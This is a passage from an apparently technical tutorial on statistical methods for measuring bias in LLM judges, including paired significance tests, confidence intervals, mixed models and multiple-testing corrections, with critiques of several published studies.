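The standard deviation in points is more useful here than the intraclass correlation, which depends heavily on the choice of responses. The responses in Yagubyan's study differed little in quality. From the published figures, the variance between questions was about 0.44 and the noise variance 0.36, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.55. If the same judges had scored responses that ranged from poor to excellent, with a standard deviation of 2 points and the same noise, the correlation would have been $4/(4 + 0.36) = 0.92$. Yagubyan follows psychometric convention in calling a judge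 "poor to moderate" on the basis of such a ratio, but that rating partly reflects the choice of responses.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates the same problem for KR-20, a related statistic that measures how consistently a checklist's yes/no items rank the responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten statements each and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct labels, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. Zhu recommends always reporting the spread of the responses alongside a reliability ratio.

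Intraclass correlation doesn't measure bias, and a judge with highly repeatable scores can still be biased. Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove bias either. In Sunkavalli's data, averaging made the judges' scores more stable but no closer to the human scores.

### CALM's error rates

CALM measures two of its biases with scores. The test for self-enhancement compares the score $y_{\text{self}}$ that a judge gives its own response with the score $y_{\text{other}}$ that other models give the same response. The test for refinement awareness compares the score $y_{\text{ref}}$ of a revised answer on its own with the score $y'_{\text{ref}}$ when the judge also sees the revision history. Ye and colleagues turn both comparisons into an error rate:

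$$\left|1 - \frac{y_{\text{self}}}{y_{\text{other}}}\right|, \qquad \left|1 - \frac{y_{\text{ref}}}{y'_{\text{ref}}}\right|.$$

Because the formula takes an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a model scores its own responses higher or lower than other models do. By this measure, ChatGPT (8.9%) and Claude 3.5 (7.5%) have similar self-enhancement biases, but recalculating the differences from the published means shows that they go in opposite directions. ChatGPT gave its own responses 5.21 points on average, while other models gave them 5.72. Claude 3.5 gave its own responses 7.04 points, while other models gave them 6.55. Of the two, only Claude 3.5 showed anything like self-enhancement.

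| Judge | Own minus others' score | Error rate | With minus without history | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.51 | 8.9% | −0.29 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | +0.08 | 1.2% | +0.14 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | +0.12 | 1.7% | −0.24 | 3.3% |
| GLM-4 | +0.09 | 1.2% | +0.09 | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | +0.49 | 7.5% | +0.17 | 2.2% |
| Qwen2 | +1.06 | 16.1% | +0.10 | 1.3% |

Losing the sign of the score change matters even more for refinement awareness. Ye and colleagues describe this bias as a tendency to score refined answers higher, but the two judges with the highest error rates, ChatGPT and GPT-4o, gave lower scores when they saw the refinement history.

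The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If a scale from 1 to 10 is renumbered from 0 to 9, every score drops by one point. The judges' behaviour and the differences in points stay the same, but ChatGPT's error rate rises from 8.9% to 10.8% and Claude 3.5's from 7.5% to 8.8%. Percentages make sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as weight, but a judge's scale has none.

Even with the sign kept and the ratio dropped, the self-enhancement figures would still not measure bias, because the two scores come from different judges. Claude 3.5 may simply give higher scores in general, and the differences in strictness that Sunkavalli found are much larger than half a point out of ten. As with CoBBLEr's self-preference rates, a fair test also has to compare the judge's scores for its rivals with the other judges' scores for them. In a made-up example, a judge gives its own responses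 7.0 points and its rivals' responses 6.9, while the other judges give them 6.5 and 6.4. The judge scores both sets half a point higher than the others do, so its self-preference is zero, but CALM's formula would give it an error rate of 7.7%.

Some of the small differences may be noise. CALM used 150 items to measure self-enhancement. If a single score has noise of 0.60 points, as in Yagubyan's experiment, the average of 150 scores has a standard error of about 0.05, so GPT-4-Turbo's 0.08 is unremarkable.

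### Ceilings and ordinal measures

The responses in Yagubyan's study averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A cue that raises such scores can add at most 0.7 points on average, while one that lowers them could subtract several. A small positive shift and a large negative one might therefore come from equally strong preferences. To measure how far a cue can raise scores, an experimenter has to add it to responses that leave room for an increase. A ceiling also reduces the spread of the scores, which lowers the intraclass correlation and inflates any shift divided by that spread.

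Averaging points assumes that the step from 5 to 6 means as much as the step from 9 to 10. An ordinal measure avoids this assumption because it uses only the order of the scores. The simplest is the probability that the perturbed score exceeds the original, with ties counting half:

$$P(\hat{s} > s) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat{s} = s).$$

A value of 0.5 means that increases and decreases are equally common. In the example with the 0.30-point shift, normally distributed differences would give about 0.60. The comparison has to stay within each item. Comparing a random perturbed response with a random original one would give only 0.54, because differences in quality between responses would mask much of the cue's effect.

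Ordinal measures have weaknesses too. Noise pulls them towards 0.5, so averaging four scores would raise the 0.60 to 0.63, much as it raises $d_z$. They also ignore the size of a change. If a cue adds one point to 60 of 100 responses and takes four points from each of the other 40, the probability that it raises a score is 0.60, but the mean score falls by one point. When the two measures disagree, readers need both, and preferably the shares of increases, ties and decreases as well.

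### Using the whole score distribution

Most judges return whole numbers, which can hide a small shift. Before a judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. Suppose it gives 7 a 90% probability and 8 a 10% probability, and a cue changes these to 60% and 40%. At temperature zero the judge answers 7 both times, so the measured shift is zero, even though the mean of the distribution rises from 7.1 to 7.4. Sampling one score per prompt would reveal the shift over many items, but would add a lot of noise. The ordinal measure also works on the distributions. Drawing one score at random from each gives the version with the cue the higher score 36% of the time and the lower score 6% of the time.

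*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the average of a judge's score distribution with its most probable score, measuring how often each ranked the response humans preferred above the one they rejected. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, prompts and data sets. Much of the most probable score's disadvantage came from ties. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 35%. When the averages broke these ties, they favoured the response humans preferred in 72% and 69% of cases, so the distributions contained information that the most probable scores had lost.

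Using 99 possible scores instead of nine cut Llama's ties to 24% but slightly raised GPT-4o's, to 20%. Presumably GPT-4o still gives the same few scores repeatedly.

This evidence concerns accuracy, and the experiments did not add cues to the responses. Still, a measure that can detect a slight preference between two responses should also be better at detecting a slight shift in such a preference. The method requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers. Averaging repeated scores at an ordinary temperature can substitute for it but requires more model calls.

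Using the probability distribution over scores works less well when the judge writes an explanation first. Asking for an explanation reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. The distribution depends on the explanation the judge has just written, and another explanation might have led to a different one. The narrow spread therefore understates the judge's noise, and an experimenter has to sample several explanations to measure the rest.

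### Probability shifts in typed decision models

A typed decision model returns a probability for each response, so there is no need to reconstruct one. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the response that the cue targets, $\hat{p}_i$ its probability on the perturbed prompt, and $p'_i$ its probability when the original prompt is sent again. Lukassen and colleagues define the mean shift and the *noise floor* as

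$$\Delta p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - p_i), \qquad \sigma_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p'_i - p_i|,$$

where $n$ is the number of perturbed prompts. These are the median shifts over their eight models.

| Cue | Shift in the probability of the targeted response |
|---|---|
| Emotional tone | −0.27 |
| Fake citation on the better response | −0.17 |
| Fake citation on the worse response | −0.12 |
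| Padding on the better response | −0.06 |
| Padding on the worse response | −0.02 |
| Name of a strong model | +0.04 |
| Move to second place | +0.05 |
| Claimed majority | +0.10 |

The models favour answers backed by a claimed majority and disfavour those with an emotional tone or citations. The shift also grows with the strength of the cue, from 0.06 for a claimed majority of 60% to 0.13 for one of 90%. But a median can hide differences between models. Five models favoured the answer shown second, Clef Flash by as much as 0.10, while Solar Decide shifted by 0.12 in the opposite direction.

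Probabilities, like scores, have a floor and a ceiling. A sad tone lowered the probability of the better response by 0.56 and that of the worse response by only 0.04. The models had chosen the better response in nearly all of these pairs, so the worse one probably had little probability to lose. Its small shift doesn't prove that the tone mattered less. Converting probabilities to log-odds would stretch the ends of the scale, so that a change from 0.02 to 0.01 counts for more than one from 0.50 to 0.49. But it would also magnify tiny errors near 0 or 1, such as those from rounding. Jev, for example, rounds its probabilities to two decimals.

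The noise floor was 0.003 for the median model. With fake citations on the worse response, swapped order, claimed majorities and emotional tone, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without a change of verdict. The verdict flipped on about as many prompts. A shift of 0.10 is over thirty times the noise floor, so judge noise can hardly explain these shifts, though the mere presence of extra text might explain some of them. Among all prompts on which the models kept their verdict, the probability moved by more than 0.10 in 7% to 9% of cases after a neutral note or an irrelevant sentence, compared with 27% to 32% for the strongest cues.

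The noise floor is a good reference for a single prompt but a misleading one for the mean shift, because it averages *absolute* changes, whereas opposite changes cancel in the mean shift. Solar Decide has a noise floor of about 0.10. Random changes of that size, if roughly normally distributed, would typically move the mean over this test's 439 prompts by only about 0.006. The name of a strong model shifts the judge's probabilities by a mean of 0.07, which is well above 0.006 despite being below the noise floor. A like-for-like comparison uses either the mean absolute changes with the cue and on repetition, or the two signed means.

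Lukassen and colleagues point out that these hidden shifts matter when the probability serves as a reward in training. The model being trained writes responses, the judge rates them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of response that the judge rates highly. For example, a judge might give a response a 0.80 probability of being better than a fixed reference answer, and 0.90 once the response claims that most people agree with it. Both versions beat the reference, so a reward based only on the verdict would be the same for both, but a reward equal to the probability would be 0.10 higher for the version with the claim.

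Over many training steps, judge noise largely averages out, while a shift affects training in the same direction each time. General leniency is less of a problem when the training method compares several responses to the same question, because points the judge gives to all of them cancel. Points for a cue don't cancel this way, since the model can learn to include the cue in some responses but not others.

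The sign of the shift indicates what a model trained on the judge's scores would learn. Rewards from these typed decision models would discourage citations. This may be harmless or even useful when the sources are invented, as they were in the experiment. Lukassen and colleagues did not test real sources, but if the judges mark those down too, the model would learn to stop citing them.

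## Paired tests and confidence intervals

Chance can produce an apparent bias if the judge's verdicts on the same input vary between runs, or if the experimenter happens to pick items on which the cue has an unusually large effect. A significance test gives the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some *null hypothesis* is true. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

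Three null hypotheses are easy to confuse. As before, $p_i$ is the probability that the judge chooses the cued response on item $i$ without the cue, and $q_i$ is the probability with the cue.

| Null hypothesis | In symbols | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The judge never flips | flip rate = 0 | none |
| The cue has no net effect | average of $q_i - p_i$ = 0 | McNemar's test |
| The cue has no effect on any item | $p_i = q_i$ for every item | permutation test within items |

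The hypothesis that a judge never flips is false for any noisy judge, with or without a cue, so a confidence interval for the flip rate that excludes zero is not evidence of bias. The other two hypotheses, that the cue has no effect on any item and that it has no net effect, do concern the cue. No effect on any item implies no net effect, but the net effect is also zero if the cue shifts verdicts in one direction on some items and in the other direction on equally many others.

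### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, the items whose two verdicts differ. If the two calls are independent draws, item $i$ moves towards the cued response with probability $(1-p_i)q_i$ and away from it with probability $p_i(1-q_i)$. If the cue has no effect, both probabilities equal

$$p_i(1-p_i).$$

The chance that noise flips a verdict is large for a close call and tiny for a firm one, but it is the same in both directions, so on average noise adds equal numbers of discordant pairs each way. The test therefore remains valid for a noisy judge.

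In the invented data set, a fake citation moved 44 verdicts towards the cited response and 12 away from it. If the citation had no effect, those 56 discordant pairs would behave like 56 tosses of a fair coin. The exact form of the test adds up the probabilities of 44 or more heads and doubles the sum to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=44}^{56}\binom{56}{k}\frac{1}{2^{56}} \approx 0.00002.$$

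The usual approximation compares the following statistic with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and gives about the same p-value:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(44-12)^2}{44+12} \approx 18.3.$$

Neither calculation uses the 344 items with unchanged verdicts. If the items are a random sample from a larger population, the coin-toss argument also holds when the cue affects individual items but has no net effect.

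The items must be independent, and only the cue may differ systematically between the two conditions. If an experimenter sends all the original prompts on Monday and all the perturbed ones on Friday, an unannounced model update in between could look like an effect of the cue. Sending the two kinds of prompt in random order avoids this.

The choice between the exact and approximate forms of the test rarely matters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared several versions in simulations with 500 items, and all had false-positive rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%. The exact test was slightly less likely to detect a real effect. In a comparison of two language models on 10,042 shared questions, the approximate test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054. Only the first value is below 0.05, but the evidence is practically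 the same.

For response order, a pair is discordant if the judge picks the first-placed response in both orders (FF) or the second-placed response in both orders (SS). Zhang and colleagues counted 38 FF and 68 SS pairs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. McNemar's statistic is $(38-68)^2/106 \approx 8.5$, with a p-value of about 0.004. If several of their pairs share a source text, the true p-value is probably higher.

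McNemar's test cannot detect effects that cancel. In the earlier example of a repeatable judge with FF = SS = 0.2, the statistic is zero, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not change that.

### The permutation test of the CALM re-run

In their re-run of CALM, Lukassen and colleagues test the excess, which counts flips in both directions. They reason that if the cue has no effect, sending the perturbed prompt is equivalent to sending the original again, so swapping the "repeat" and "perturbed" labels on an item's verdicts should make no difference.

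Suppose a judge picks response A when it first sees an item and A again on the repeat. It then picks B, A and B on three versions of the item with different citations. The first verdict stays fixed as the reference. A computer randomly chooses one of the other four verdicts (A, B, A and B) to serve as the repeat, and the remaining three serve as the perturbed verdicts.

An item with three versions counts three times in both the consistency rate and the robustness rate. In the real data, the repeat matches the reference, which counts as three matches, and one perturbed verdict matches the reference, so the item contributes 3 − 1 = 2 to the excess. In the shuffled data, the item contributes 2 if the computer draws an A as the repeat and 0 − 2 = −2 if it draws a B. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average contribution is zero.

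Shuffling every item in this way, adding up the contributions and dividing by the number of perturbed prompts gives one value of the excess that could have arisen without any effect. Lukassen and colleagues do this $B = 10{,}000$ times. If $\Delta$ is the observed excess and $\Delta^{(b)}$ the excess in shuffle $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{B+1}\left(1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\bigl[|\Delta^{(b)}| \ge |\Delta|\bigr]\right).$$

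The added 1 counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero.

With one version per item, each shuffle either swaps the repeat and perturbed verdicts or leaves them alone. Only items where the two verdicts differ can affect the result. In the invented data set, the citation flipped 56 verdicts and repetition flipped 24. Items whose verdicts flipped both times drop out of both counts, which leaves the difference of 32 unchanged. The evidence is therefore weakest if no item flipped both times, and even then, 56 against 24 gives a p-value below 0.001.

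This test would detect the repeatable judge whose position effects cancelled in McNemar's test, because that judge's excess is 40 points. However, the excess cannot detect the cue's effect on items where the judge was evenly split before the cue. An experimenter who has sent both prompts twice can instead use the two-repeat value as the test statistic and shuffle all four verdicts.

If the service returns a stored answer for the repeat, the excess is too large, and the permutation test may find an effect where none exists. McNemar's test avoids this problem because it does not use the repeat.

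### Tests for scores

For a judge that gives scores, the differences $d_i = \hat{s}_i - s_i$ take the place of flips. The *paired t-test* divides their mean by its standard error. In the earlier invented example, a cue raised scores by 0.30 points on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.2. With 100 responses,

$$t = \frac{0.30}{1.2/\sqrt{100}} = 2.5,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.014 and a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.54 points. The test assumes that the responses are independent and that the *mean* difference is roughly normally distributed. The scores themselves can be lumpy whole numbers if there are enough of them, but in a small sample a few extreme differences can distort the result.

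A *sign-flip permutation test* does not assume that the differences are normally distributed. If the cue has no effect, both scores come from the same distribution, so a difference of +2 was as likely as one of −2. The test therefore reverses the sign of each difference with probability one half, recalculates the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these means at least as far from zero as the observed mean. For verdicts coded as +1, 0 and −1, this is the same as the exact McNemar test.

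The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* drops the zero differences, ranks the rest by absolute size, and compares the rank sums of the increases and decreases. Extreme values have less influence than in the t-test. The test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. This holds if the cue has no effect, but it can fail if the cue has effects that average to zero. Near the top of a scale, for instance, a cue might raise many scores by one point and lower a few by several.

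These tests can even point in opposite directions. In the earlier case, a cue adds one point to each of 60 responses and takes four points from each of 40 others. A sign test, which counts only directions, finds 60 increases and 40 decreases (p = 0.057). The t-test shows a clear decrease (t ≈ −4.1), as does the signed-rank test (p ≈ 0.013). The mean shift measures whether the cue raises scores on average, while the sign test measures whether it raises them more often than it lowers them.

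The pairs in a paired test must also suit the claim. Yagubyan used the signed-rank test to compare the average scores of responses A and B over 29 questions and found no significant difference for either judge (p = 0.827 and 0.126). Yagubyan concludes that the judges declare winners even though their scores are statistically indistinguishable. But this test shows only whether the A responses scored systematically higher or lower than the B responses. If A were clearly better on half of the questions and B on the other half, the test would show no significant difference.

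The same data suggest that the scores did distinguish some of the responses. Each average came from 50 scores whose noise had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.12 points. Noise alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 0.10 points per question, and the judges' average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points.

### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

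A confidence interval shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data. For the net shift on $n$ items, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_{\text{towards}} + n_{\text{away}} - \frac{(n_{\text{towards}} - n_{\text{away}})^2}{n}}.$$

In the invented data set, the standard error is 1.83 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point shift is $8 \pm 1.96 \times 1.83$, or about 4.4 to 11.6 points.

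The excess is also 8 points, but its interval depends on how many items flipped in both comparisons, which the totals do not show. If ten items did, the interval would be about 4.3 to 11.7 points.

The *bootstrap* gives an interval for almost any statistic without a special formula. The computer draws 400 items at random from the 400 in the data set, *with replacement*, so some items appear twice or more and others not at all. It recalculates the statistic on this sample, then repeats both steps, usually thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

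When items are resampled, each item's verdicts have to stay together, including the repeat and the verdict on every version. The versions share a question and two responses, and all are compared with the same original verdict. If that verdict was a fluke, all twelve identity notes on the item may appear to flip it. Resampling the twelve prompts separately would treat that one fluke as twelve independent observations.

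In the re-run, Perplexity Decider practically never changed its verdict when a prompt was repeated, but it changed 38% of its verdicts when the better response had a fake citation. The 450 prompts in this test came from 150 items, each tested with three citations. Treating all 450 as independent would give an interval of about 34 to 42 points. Lukassen and colleagues resampled items instead and got an interval of 31 to 46 points. This is almost as wide as if there had been only 150 prompts, which means the three citations on an item usually had the same effect.

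Resampling items does not always widen the interval this much. For emotional tone, the same model's interval is 26 to 32 points, based on 1,193 prompts from 150 items, and treating the prompts as independent would give nearly the same interval. Results differed greatly between versions of the same item because half of the versions put the tone on the worse response, where it hardly ever flipped a verdict.

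Items can be related, as in CoBBLEr, where 105 pairs of responses share each question. The bootstrap must then resample whole questions, not individual pairs. It works poorly when there are few such groups or few flips. If a judge flips on none of 500 items, every new sample contains no flips, and the interval has zero width. But a judge with a true flip rate of 0.6% would show no flips in 500 items about 5% of the time.

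### Significance and size

A highly repeatable judge can show a statistically significant bias from very few flips. If the judge never changes a verdict on repetition and a cue flips six of 439 verdicts, the permutation test gives a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^6 \approx 0.03$, even though the cue affected only 1.4% of the items.

The experimenter must therefore also fix a *smallest effect of interest* in advance, a margin below which a bias is too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues chose an excess of 5 percentage points. They call the result a *bias* if the whole 95% interval lies above the margin, *no bias* if it lies entirely below, and *unclear* if the interval contains the margin.

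| Judge and cue | Excess (points) | 95% interval | Significant? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev, real model names | 15 | 12 to 18 | yes | bias |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, citation on the worse response | 9 | 2 to 15 | yes | unclear |
| Perplexity Decider, irrelevant sentence | 2 | 1 to 3 | yes | no bias |
| Qwen3.8-27B, real model names | 1 | −2 to 4 | no | no bias |

Of the 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a cue that should not change the verdict, 81 had a significant excess after adjusting for the number of tests, but only 43 counted as a bias. In the invented data set, the net shift is clearly not zero, but its confidence interval starts at 4.4 points, so the data do not show that the shift exceeds a 5-point margin.

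The margin is a judgment call, and Lukassen and colleagues also give results for 2 and 10 points. The median typed decision model is biased in 8.5 of the twelve tests at 2 points and in four at 10 points. A 5-point margin may be reasonable for a rough quality filter, but it is too lenient for a leaderboard where neighbouring models are one point apart.

A non-significant result does not show that a judge is unaffected, because the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. In *equivalence testing*, the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as a chosen margin, so rejecting it is evidence that the effect is smaller. For a net shift with a margin of 5 points, this takes two one-sided tests, one against a shift of +5 points or more and one against a shift of −5 or less. Running both at the 5% level is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between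 −5 and +5.

Suppose a cue moves one verdict towards the cued response and one away from it on 40 items. The net shift is zero, but its 90% interval, from −5.8 to 5.8 points, is too wide to show that any net shift is smaller than 5 points. Ten verdicts in each direction on 400 items would give an interval from −1.8 to 1.8 points, which is narrow enough. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 in both cases. Even in the larger experiment, the cue could have opposite effects on different items.

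The re-run's "no bias" outcome works like an equivalence test, with the stricter 95% interval. This outcome is less reliable for noisy judges because the excess tends to understate their bias. That makes the rule less likely to declare a bias, but it can also cause the rule to miss a real one and report "no bias".

It can also leave a real preference undecided. When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw real model names, its excess was 6 points, with an interval from 3 to 10, so the outcome was "unclear". But 15% of its verdicts flipped, and the share of verdicts for the response with the stronger model's name rose by 10 points. On 439 items, roughly 55 verdicts moved towards that name and 11 away from it, which gives an interval of about 6.5 to 13.5 points for the net shift. The net shift exceeds the 5-point margin even allowing for rounding in the published rates.

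### A sign test on 29 questions

Yagubyan tested two judges for position bias by counting the questions on which response A won the most trials. This is a sign test. Like the exact form of McNemar's test, it compares the count with what fair coin tosses would produce, in this case one toss per question.

| Judge | Questions on which A won | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 of 29 | 0.024 |
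| GPT-4.1-mini | 17 of 29 | 0.458 |

Yagubyan takes this as evidence that GPT-4o-mini favours the first position, but it is unclear what A stands for. Yagubyan describes the order of the responses as random in each trial and defines A as the response shown first, but the paper's limitations define A as GPT-4o-mini's response and B as GPT-4o's. If A is always the same response and the order is random, the 21 wins show a preference for GPT-4o-mini's responses and are not evidence of position bias.

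The individual results make a pure position effect unlikely. On five questions, both judges chose A in all 50 trials, and on another, both chose B in all 50. If A meant the first position, both judges would have to ignore the responses completely on all six questions and switch to the second position on the same one. More plausibly, A refers to the same response in every trial, whether or not the order actually changed. Yagubyan's finding that 24 of the 29 questions show a significant position bias is open to the same objection, since a judge that consistently prefers the better response would produce the same result.

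A won 17 of 29 questions with GPT-4.1-mini, which would not show that the model is balanced even if A were the first position. The 95% interval for its share of A wins runs from roughly 40% to 75%, which includes GPT-4o-mini's 72%. On three of the 12 questions that A did not win, the most common verdict was "tie". Without those three, the count is 17 against 9, and the p-value falls to 0.17.

Yagubyan nevertheless concludes that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini differ in their position bias. One significant and one non-significant result do not establish a difference, and the appropriate test compares the judges question by question. A won with GPT-4o-mini but not with GPT-4.1-mini on five questions, and the reverse happened on one. An exact test on these six questions gives a p-value of 0.22.

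A better design would record which response the judge chose and its position in every trial. The experimenter could then count FF and SS pairs, or compare how often each response wins when shown first and when shown second.

### A test against parity

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether typing errors change how language models judge social bias in a text. The judges read 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina, and decided whether each response pointed to one of the two people or remained neutral. Ryu and colleagues then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and compared the verdicts before and after.

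| Judge | From neutral to one person | From one person to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

They applied a binomial test against parity, which is McNemar's test with "neutral or not" as the verdict. The imbalance is significant for all judges except GPT-5.4. The test is valid even for a judge that calls most responses neutral and so has more neutral verdicts that can change. If the errors had no effect, both verdicts would be draws from the same distribution, so changes in the two directions would still be equally likely.

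Rejecting parity does not, however, rule out that the errors merely make the judge less accurate. Ryu and colleagues argue that a simple loss of accuracy would produce equal numbers of changes in both directions, but two of the three possible verdicts name a person. If a judge could not read some of the texts and chose among the three verdicts at random, it would move away from "neutral" two to two and a half times as often as towards it, given how often these judges originally chose each verdict. Llama's ratio of 120 and Qwen's of 5.6 are far above that range, but it is not clear that Gemma's 3.4 is.

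GPT-5.4's result comes much closer to showing that a judge is unaffected than Yagubyan's 17 of 29 does. The net shift is 6 of 3,822 verdicts, or 0.16 percentage points. The 95% interval would be about −0.2 to 0.5 points if the responses were independent, but they are not, because Ryu and colleagues combined each of 42 questions with 91 pairs of names. Even if the 91 responses to each question were perfectly correlated, the interval would be about −3.4 to 3.8 points, still within a margin of 5 points. These intervals cover only the share of neutral verdicts, not changes from one person to the other.

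To account for the repeated questions, Ryu and colleagues also ran a sign test with one observation per question, using a combination of typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation. For Llama, changes away from "neutral" outnumbered the reverse on 41 of the 42 questions, with one tie. The split was 39 questions to 1 for Qwen and 14 to 6 for Gemma (p = 0.12), with Gemma tied on the other 22. The result for Llama and Qwen therefore does not depend on a few unusual questions.

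### When to use a mixed model

Counting each question once discards information, because a question with 30 changes in one direction and none in the other counts the same as a question with a single change. It also ignores that the same 91 pairs of names recur in every question. Ryu and colleagues suggest a model with *random effects* for questions and pairs of names. The model gives each question and each pair its own adjustment, and treats each adjustment as a draw from a normal distribution.

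For a binary verdict, a simple *logistic mixed model* of this kind is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{cued response wins}) = \alpha + \beta x + u_i + v_i x,$$

where the logit is the log-odds, and $x$ is 1 with the cue and 0 without it. The coefficient $\beta$ is the cue's typical effect. The random effect $u_i$ allows for the judge's original preference on item $i$, and $v_i$ allows the cue's effect to differ between items. Leaving out $v_i$ when the effects do vary usually makes the interval for $\beta$ too narrow.

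For one judge, one cue and one version per item, McNemar's test is simpler than a mixed model and needs fewer assumptions. A mixed model can also fit poorly if the judge almost always gives the same verdict when an item is repeated, because nearly all the $p_i$ are then close to 0 or 1 and a normal distribution describes their log-odds badly. The mixed model is better when the data have several overlapping groups, or when the aim is to find out which verdicts flip.

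Lukassen and colleagues modeled the odds that a verdict would flip, using 100,668 verdicts from the eight typed decision models. The odds roughly halved with each additional 0.1 of probability that a model gave to its original choice. The relative length of the two responses made no clear difference. Verdicts that were originally correct had about 1.5 times the odds of flipping, largely because most of the cues could only turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

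Another mixed model tested whether typed decision models and the language-model judges of 2026 flip on the same prompts. It gave each prompt one effect for each kind of judge, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.95. The exact value is uncertain because the correlation reached its upper limit of 1 in four of the eleven fits for individual tests.

These models predict flips rather than the excess, so judge noise also affects their coefficients. At the same stated confidence, Solar Decide had about three times Jev's odds of a flip, but it also changes many verdicts on identical prompts. A mixed model also cannot separate effects that the design confounds. The odds of a flip were 18 times as high for emotional tone as for the neutral note, but the tone test used maths and science questions and the note test used open-ended ones, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

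## Testing many biases and many judges at once

A study that tests fifteen judges for twelve biases runs 180 tests. If no judge were biased at all, about nine of them would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{180}$, or 99.99%. The re-run of CALM by Lukassen and colleagues has this size, with twelve tests and fifteen judges. (The test with nonsense reasoning has no p-value, which leaves 165.)

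### Two error rates and three corrections

A *family* is a set of tests whose errors the experimenter wants to control together. Let $R$ be the number of null hypotheses that the experimenter rejects in the family, and $V$ the number of these that are in fact true. The two usual error rates are

$$\text{family-wise error rate} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

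The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive. The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the significant results. At a false discovery rate of 5%, a list of 40 significant biases would typically contain about two false ones.

Suppose that six tests of one judge give the invented p-values below. Without correction, five of them are significant at the 5% level.

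| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Rejected | | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, here six. Each true null hypothesis then has at most a 0.83% chance of being falsely rejected. The chance of any false rejection across the six tests is at most the sum of these chances, which is no more than 5%.

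*Holm* tests the p-values from smallest to largest, comparing each with 0.05 divided by the number of hypotheses not yet rejected, so the thresholds are 0.05/6, then 0.05/5, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold (p = 0.03 in this example). This also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. For example, if three of the six null hypotheses are true, none of the three has been rejected when Holm first reaches one of them, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/3. Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so the main reason to use Bonferroni is that it is easy to apply to confidence intervals.

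*Benjamini–Hochberg* controls the false discovery rate. It compares the $i$-th smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05\,i/m$, finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, and rejects the corresponding hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. If the third p-value had been 0.028, above its threshold of 0.025, the procedure would still have rejected the third hypothesis because the fourth p-value meets its threshold.

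### Certifying one judge or screening many

If a developer drops a judge whenever any of its twelve tests finds a bias, one false positive is enough to reject a good judge. Holm's method is the natural choice here because it controls the family-wise error rate. A researcher who screens 180 combinations for biases worth a follow-up experiment can tolerate a few false positives. Benjamini–Hochberg is a better choice for that researcher because it misses fewer real effects.

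None of these corrections helps to show that a judge is *free* of bias. They make a bias harder to detect, so a stricter correction makes every judge look better. Certifying that a judge is free of bias requires equivalence tests, which need no correction if the judge has to pass all twelve. A judge with a bias at or above the margin passes the test for that bias at most 5% of the time, so it passes all twelve at most 5% of the time. A correction is necessary if the certificate lists the individual tests that the judge passed.

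### Choosing the family

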